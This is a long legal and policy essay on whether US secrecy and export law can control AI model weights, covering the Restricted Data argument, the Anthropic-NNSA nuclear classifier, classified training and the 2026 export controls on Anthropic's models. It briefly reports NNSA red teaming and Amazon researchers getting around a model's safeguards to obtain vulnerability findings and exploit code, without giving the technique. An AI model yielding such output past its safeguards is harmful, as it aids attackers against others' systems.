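Developers have warned of this danger since 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated a warning from about a year earlier that the most capable models might pose real risks within two or three years, including help with nuclear weapons. It now thought those risks were "substantially closer". Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, cite this statement in arguing that the law on Restricted Data could apply to AI companies.

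### The argument from the Atomic Energy Act

Zhang and Henderson first argue that a model's answer may communicate Restricted Data if it combines public facts into instructions for a nuclear weapon. The government made a similar claim about Howard Morland's magazine article in 1979. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even when every fact came from a public source. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

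They then extend the argument to weights. If the public can retrieve weapons information from an open-weight model, its weights, or perhaps only the ones responsible for that information, might be secret from the moment training encoded it in them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so in that case the answers might be secret but not the model itself. Filtering works poorly on an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can remove the filter.

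In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the federal Act may already occupy this field and override the nuclear part of such state laws.

### Whether weights are "data"

A model's plain-language answer about weapon design easily fits the legal definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" weapon design and has no exception for machine-written text. It is harder to say whether a file of weights fits. An encrypted weapons report is still Restricted Data, even though nobody can read it without a key. If a simple question to a model reliably produces such a report, the model's weights work much like an encrypted copy.

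But a model may work out a design from general physics and public facts when someone asks, without having stored one. The young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment did the same in the 1960s. Their finished design was Restricted Data, but nobody suggested that their education was. By that reasoning, the ability to produce a secret is different from the secret itself.

Courts would struggle to apply this distinction. Training spreads what a model learns across a great many weights, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones hold a particular fact, so classifying only those weights is not practical at present. The user's contribution also matters, because if an expert needs weeks of skilled questioning to get a design from a model, much of the design came from the expert.

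Read literally, the Energy Department's prepublication review rule could require a developer to submit an open-weight model before release if the developer suspects that it contains weapons information. The department's reviewers are used to reading documents, but they could only sample a model's possible outputs.

### Who communicates the secret, and with what intent

When a customer questions a private model, the company's servers send the answer, so the company is the obvious defendant even if no employee saw it. With an open-weight model, the user runs a copy on their own computer, and the developer's only act was to release the weights, perhaps a year earlier. A case against the developer would therefore depend on the weights themselves being Restricted Data, which is the weakest part of the argument.

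For the serious offences, prosecutors would also have to prove that the company intended to cause harm or had reason to believe harm would follow. Zhang and Henderson suggest that prosecutors could use a company's own warnings to show that it had reason to believe this. A company that studies its models and publishes the risks would then face more legal risk than one that never studied them. A general warning about future models is also weak evidence that a company expected someone to misuse a particular answer.

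The lesser offence of knowing disclosure requires no intent to harm, and it could apply to the several AI developers that are now government contractors. But it carries only a small fine, and it would be hard to prove that a developer knowingly disclosed something in an answer that its model generated automatically and no employee had read.

The 1979 ruling supports less of this than Zhang and Henderson's "high chance" implies. It was preliminary, and they acknowledge that it does not bind other courts. Judge Warren also had a finished article to read, whereas a judge asked to block a model's release would have to consider a model that can produce endless answers, nearly all of them harmless. The constitutional position is also unclear. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on releasing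 open models as a prior restraint.

An injunction under the Act seems possible if someone is about to publish a model's detailed answer. Treating weights as Restricted Data is plausible only if the model readily outputs specific weapons information. A developer that tried to prevent such output seems unlikely to be convicted of a crime.

### What an uncleared company can know

To obey the law, a company needs to know which answers are secret, but the government generally cannot tell it. An uncleared company cannot see the detailed classification guides, and a list of forbidden answers would itself contain weapons secrets.

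Uncleared employees cannot reliably test a model for Restricted Data. If they ask it how to design a weapon, they may be unable to tell whether the reply is a real secret, a textbook fact or a mistake stated with confidence. If it is a real secret, the company may not be free to share the test record with its own engineers.

In April 2024 Anthropic partnered with the NNSA to have cleared experts do the testing. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the public announcement of the resulting nuclear classifier to 21 August 2025.

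### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones, rather as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic and the NNSA developed it in several steps:

- The NNSA drew on its testing to write a list of signs that separate questions about weapons development from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
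- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, because it did not want to hand over its customers' conversations and the agency could not hand over its secrets.
- The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of 80. In ordinary use, where almost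 every conversation is harmless, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the prompts were deliberately concerning, and a spy would presumably be more careful. All these results come from Anthropic itself.

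The classifier reduces the chance of a dangerous answer. It can flag conversations that resemble weapons work, but Anthropic cannot use it to settle the legal question of whether a particular reply is Restricted Data. It also runs separately from Claude's weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA. It later cited the classifier as a past project in an announcement on working with the Energy Department's laboratories, and said it hoped for broader arrangements. OpenAI had meanwhile found another way to work with the laboratories. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promised a selective review of nuclear security uses and advice from OpenAI researchers who hold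 clearances. Those researchers can discuss secrets with the laboratories but cannot explain them to uncleared colleagues.

### Commercial weights at Los Alamos

In May 2025 OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model, then one of the company's leading ones, was to be installed on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers first used it for many kinds of science. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by 28 August Venado was running o3 on a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it. The move to the classified network cut off some unclassified projects.

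Venado is not connected to the internet, so this copy of the weights is probably safer than the copies on OpenAI's commercial servers. Even inside the laboratory, some of the most sensitive nuclear data stays on magnetic tapes rather than on an accessible network.

Using a model to answer questions does not change its weights. If scientists at Los Alamos only enter secret documents into o3 as prompts, the weights file still contains only what OpenAI put there. Sending the laboratory a copy does not make OpenAI's original secret either. The questions, the answers and any stored conversations may be Restricted Data, and the laboratory would presumably treat the drives holding the weights as classified because they have been inside a classified machine.

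### Training on classified data

Training a model on secret documents changes its weights. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, so someone who can question the model may be able to extract the documents' contents. Weights trained on Restricted Data therefore very probably become Restricted Data, even if a company supplied the original model.

The weapons laboratories have begun preparing for this kind of training. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together without exchanging their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, then software averaged the three sets of weights into one model and sent it back for the next round. Executives at the three laboratories signed a memorandum allowing them to share weights. An NNSA official said the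 agency would need a lasting ability to train models on its classified datasets. If it uses this method to do so, each exchange of weights could transfer Restricted Data, and the laboratories would have to protect it as such a transfer.

The Pentagon has a similar plan for military secrets. In 2026 a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the department wanted companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in accredited data centres, after trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Owning the data does not determine who owns the resulting weights, but secrecy rules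 would restrict the company's use of them whoever owned them.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies cover its secret networks and a higher tier, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Wide deployment makes training on secrets riskier. Aalok Mehta, a former policy official at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared a model trained on secrets, the model might reveal them to employees who were not supposed to see them (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*).

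Nuclear secrets would make this problem worse, because a model trained on data from several Sigma categories would combine information that the Energy Department keeps apart. Blocking certain answers would not remove that information from the weights. The cautious course would be to limit access to people approved for everything in the model's training data.

The table gives the likely status of weights in five situations. Most of it is inference from the Act, the executive order and the regulations.

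| Weights | Likely status | Who may hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Private commercial model with no secret training data | Unclassified, barring a finding that it contains Restricted Data | The company and anyone it chooses |
| The same file on a classified laboratory machine | Contents unchanged, but the stored copy treated as classified | Cleared laboratory staff; the company keeps its original |
| Copy trained on Restricted Data | Restricted Data from creation | People with the right clearance, a need to know and any Sigma approval |
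| Copy trained on other military secrets | Classified at the level of its sources; Formerly Restricted Data if those sources include it | People with a matching clearance and a need to know |
| Open-weight model that readily yields weapons information | Disputed | In practice, anyone who has downloaded it |

A private company can still supply the equipment that stores secret weights. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process Restricted Data up to the Secret level. It was the first cloud authorized to do this across the agency, and it will support the NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, said the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

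### Guidance from the government

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the department's staff to follow existing secrecy markings when they train or prompt a model, and to ask a classification officer if they are unsure about an input. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled information, staff must treat it like any other spill of such data. The policy exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, which probably leaves out much of the weapons work. The first version, from December 2025, covered research to develop applications for the Genesis Mission, but the department dropped that clause a month later.

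In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) told agency staff in a government-wide notice not to enter classified information into AI systems that aren't approved for it. The notice relies on the executive order and doesn't mention Restricted Data or the status of weights trained on secrets.

Neither document specifies when the answers or weights of a private developer's model become Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing models, particularly open-weight ones and systems that can do research on their own. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller developers are approaching the same capabilities without those contacts.

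## Government control of privately built AI models, 2025 to 2026

The US government has not publicly classified any private company's model weights. It has controlled some AI models chiefly through export law, which limits what American companies can send abroad or release to foreigners, and through review arrangements that officials call voluntary. In June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide for more than two weeks.

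### The 2025 rule on model weights

The only standing rule aimed at model weights was the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the department's list of controlled items for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights had not been published. A related provision covered some weights that developers produced abroad with American technology.

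The rule regulated weights as a possible export but did not make them secret. A company could still have shared them with any American, whereas even Americans need authorization to access Restricted Data.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026, when a new regulation on chips removed the entry for weights. The entry was still in the regulations when the department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but officials relied on other powers.

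### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration began preparing an executive order on advanced AI. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by telephone. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. On 2 June President Trump signed a revised order that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

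The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on advanced models works as follows:

- Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes it a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
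- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as broadly continuing a federal approach based on voluntary tests and partnerships.

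The government can classify the benchmark because it produces the benchmark, but the company's weights remain outside the classification system. An official can therefore apply a secret standard to a commercial product without having to argue that the product is a government secret.

Civilian officials were already testing models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had worked under public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported completing more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its results while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. She objects more to a secret standard, which a developer cannot effectively challenge, than to secret test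 questions, which keep developers from training their models to pass the test.

### The June 12 letter

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

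Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Bloomberg's report, republished in News Times (2026), he required it to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and entities incorporated elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges as well.

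The restriction applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. The company switched off both models for everyone that evening because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. It left its older models running.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

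The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute about its own product, although outsiders could in principle repeat them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) summarizes the administration's account that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anonymous sources have also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness, but nobody has confirmed this.

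On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could resume.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

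Officials deliver that kind of notice in an "is-informed" letter, sent privately to one company. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before June, it had not used one to cut off every foreigner.

The Commerce Department had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

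Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the department's rules allow companies to release a finished program to foreigners in the United States even though an expert might reconstruct the source code from it.

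The same essay accepts that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology. On that reasoning, the department would have a stronger case for stopping a company from sending weights abroad, or a foreign engineer from handling them, than for stopping a foreign customer from asking the model questions. The June letter covered all three.

Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, export law generally exempts software that has already spread widely. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption.

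### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model on the same day. At the government's request it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

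Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in return, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised to give officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

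### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that they had finished but would not release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

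Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the White House's AI review framework would exempt cheaper open models. Semafor, citing the same reporting, adds that it would focus on American developers' most advanced products. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen it, since officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

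The government may also be choosing who can use restricted models. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would now need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays this report and a denial from a White House official, who said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The reported practice goes further than the order, which describes choosing partners as a joint task. But it is consistent with the June letter, in which Lutnick approved a list of organizations and kept the power to change it.

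### Remote computing and the December meeting

The regulation that repealed the weights entry in November also expanded the department's claimed authority over remote services. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including foreign ones, that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its export rules. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority.

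The regulation applies to chips and the data centres that hold them, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export. It does show that the department kept trying to control foreigners' remote use of American technology after the June letter. Model weights now have no entry on the control list, but the department can still try to restrict a particular company's weights by letter, as it did in June.

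On 3 December administration officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. These commitments concern how models behave, including whether they gain access to systems in unexpected ways. The White House's statement included no rule for keeping weights secret.

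### Comparison with Restricted Data

| | Restricted Data | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | The subject of the information | A model's score on a classified cyber benchmark | An official's judgement about one company's models |
| Who is bound | Anyone, though the penalties vary | Nobody, on paper | Anthropic |
| Whether the criteria are public | The definition is, but the detailed guides are not | No | No; the press obtained the letter |
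| How to appeal | Contest an injunction or prosecution in court | No right to appeal under the order | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |

A test of capability suits AI models better than a test of subject matter, because officials cannot read a file of weights as they would a page of calculations. Officials can also change the threshold as models improve, whereas the definition of Restricted Data has hardly changed since 1946. But developers cannot predict where the threshold will be, while physicists can look up the definition of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act.

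The letter also worked faster than the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*, because the government did not need a judge's approval and Anthropic could comply within hours. The models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The letter would have achieved little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. If the framework exempts cheaper open models, as reporters say, the government will most closely scrutinize the models that are already easiest to control.

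A company can challenge an export letter in court, but it has reasons to negotiate first. Anthropic obeyed the order but said it disagreed with it. The lawsuit came on 23 June from Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, which made an early ruling on the department's powers less likely. In 1979, the government also dropped its case before a higher court could decide the main question.

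Courts can still restrain the government in this field. In February, in a separate dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon designated the company a risk to its supply chain. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The ruling came about six months after the designation, and an AI company could lose much of a new model's commercial value in that time.

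### The administration's case

The case for control rests on the models' ability to help attackers break into computer systems. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis but accepts that public evidence supports concern about foreign military intelligence services using such models. Officials also had to rely on existing laws, and waiting for Congress would have left Fable 5 available.

On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe spoke at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. He said he had discussed the most advanced models with the president's security and economic advisers, and that it was fair to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The comparison takes up one sentence of the CIA's text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Most of the speech is about how the agency can buy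 and use new technology faster. Ratcliffe did not propose to classify models or restrict their release, and he warned that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach. The remark is good evidence of how important senior officials think these models are, but little evidence of whether they want nuclear-style secrecy.

Semafor's Reed gives a reason for keeping the framework private. He suggests that early access mainly gives the government a head start in finding uses for a model in cyber attack and defence, and that it would want to hide those uses from rivals. But he also observes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that such secrecy does little for public confidence.

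### The charge of licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the government now decides which models companies can release, when and to whom, although no statute establishes such a system. He warns that a president could use this power to favour political allies or punish a company he disliked. As an example, he imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He gives no evidence that anything like this has happened.

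Conner calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order Trump had signed ten days earlier. That is fair as a political judgment, but the legal conflict is less clear, because the disclaimer says only that the order's section on advanced models does not authorize licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick used export law, which allows the government to require a licence.

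Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come through government contracts. An agency could give bidders extra credit for having their models reviewed, then later require the review. Federal cloud security requirements developed in a similar way, starting as guidance, then becoming a condition of sale in practice, and eventually becoming law. Contractors can also pass requirements on to their suppliers, so a model developer might have to meet them without signing a government contract. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar leverage over companies that wanted its reactor data. The voluntary review of cryptography papers shows that cooperation can work without a legal order.

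The evidence of a licensing system is strongest for the few American companies that build frontier models. They have seen officials shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI changed its launch plans when the government asked. The claim that officials approve every partner list has weaker support, because it depends on anonymous sources and the White House denies it. Smaller companies and developers of open models appear to face much less control, although this is hard to check because the framework is secret.

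Sacks makes the opposite objection. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks then warned that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing its own developers. Restricting an American model protects little if a comparable foreign one is available, though it may still help if the American model is far better at the task that worries officials.

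Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Conner likewise wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Both proposals would give the government power over a model's release, which is narrower than the power to make its weights secret from the moment a company trains them.

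## Could Congress make model weights secret by law?

Congress has never passed a law to make a private company's model weights secret from the moment of training, and few people have openly proposed one. Mark and Scher come closest. They call it sound policy to have officials classify sensitive AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, and to require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a powerful model. Under their plan, the government could classify a new training method, but a developer would need something more like a licence for the finished weights.

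The government could also build the models itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. Barnett and Scher trace the idea to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such a project would have little need for a new secrecy law, because officials can already classify what the government owns. Barnett and Scher consider the project unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt.

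### Andreessen's account

The best-known report of a plan to classify AI comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a December 2024 interview, he described meetings with Biden administration officials. By his account, he told them they could not restrict mathematics that was already public, and they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

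TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reports Andreessen's claim that officials planned to limit AI to a few big companies under government control. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, brought the story up again in March 2026 while attacking Anthropic.

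Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings, according to another TechCrunch report. Andreessen was also a committed opponent of the administration by the time he gave the interview. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups.

The remark he reported exaggerates the nuclear history, since the government published much of the basic science in 1945 and mainly withheld weapon design and production methods. An official may still have said it. But the administration's only rule on weights, issued in January 2025, controlled exports and did not classify any weights, so the story is weak evidence of a settled plan.

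### Why existing law is not enough

The executive order on classification does not cover weights a company makes for itself, the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, and export law does not make anything secret among Americans.

Mark and Scher also consider the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden relied on for part of his 2023 order on AI. The Act lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but weights hardly could, since anyone who has the file can copy it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for AI, cannot punish companies that ignore them.

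Recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to stretch an old law to cover AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI qualifies, since private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the June 2026 order on covered frontier models, arguing that the president could not have made the order's review compulsory without a statute authorizing it.

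### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts have partly extended that protection to computer code. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model but not the weights. People write algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a processor executes, and say that a federal appeals court refused to treat object code as speech.

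They rely on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wrote it out in fewer than four printed pages of source code, the human-readable form of a program. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" it, which included posting it online. Two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

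In a footnote, however, the judges expressed "no opinion" on whether object code is speech, since Snuffle did not involve object code and nobody had given them evidence of how cryptographers might use it expressively. Mark and Scher therefore claim more support than the opinion gives them. The judges did uphold a ruling that freed object code from the licensing rules, but only because they could not separate object code from the rest of the regulations without rewriting them.

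The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the opinion soon after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, in its order of 30 September 1999 in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Mark and Scher say instead that the government withdrew the case. They rightly note that the decision binds no other court, but after the order it was not binding precedent in the Ninth Circuit either.

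Another passage in *Bernstein* supports their distinction better than the footnote does. The judges said "much" software is surely not expressive, and contrasted stopping the flow of scientific ideas with controlling encryption products. A paper on a training method clearly conveys ideas, while a file of weights looks more like a product.

Weights differ somewhat from object code, because a processor executes object code, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses in its calculations. Researchers also share weights so that others can check and extend their results. A university laboratory could give a court evidence of this, as Bernstein did for source code, and might persuade a judge that publishing weights is sometimes a form of scientific communication.

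Two later decisions are more useful because no court withdrew them. In the Sixth Circuit case *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations met that test.

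The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) went further in the government's favour. Film studios had sued over the posting of a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but upheld the ban on posting the program. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the judges saw the ban as targeting what the program did and affecting speech only incidentally. The government could use the same argument to defend a law against distributing weights that can break into computers. Mark and Scher add a nuclear example from 2008, when a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

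*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that weights should not receive First Amendment protection, but the EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional problems as those rules did. Based on the cases decided so far, the government would have a good chance of defending a narrow restriction on dangerous weights even if a court treated them as speech. It would have much more trouble defending a law that also covered research papers.

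### Prior restraint

A law that punishes someone for publishing can be constitutional even when an order stopping them in advance is not. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, the kind the government sought in the *Progressive* case, and to apply the Pentagon Papers test, which requires direct and immediate harm. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody could yet point to destruction caused by AI, whereas the government could point to the destruction caused by nuclear weapons. The hacking abilities that led to the 2026 controls would give a court more evidence of possible harm, although a model that can find software flaws also helps people fix them.

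A secrecy label does not by itself stop anyone from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case, nothing restrained the newspapers until the government went to court. Congress could therefore declare weights secret and punish people who publish them, without seeking injunctions. But a conviction a year later would not retrieve a file that thousands of people had copied. The government would most want an injunction before publication, which is the hardest order to obtain.

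Licensing is easier to defend. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme may need:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

The encryption regulations in *Bernstein* had almost none of these. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. The applicant could not appeal to a court. A compulsory version of the 2026 framework would have similar problems if its threshold stayed classified.

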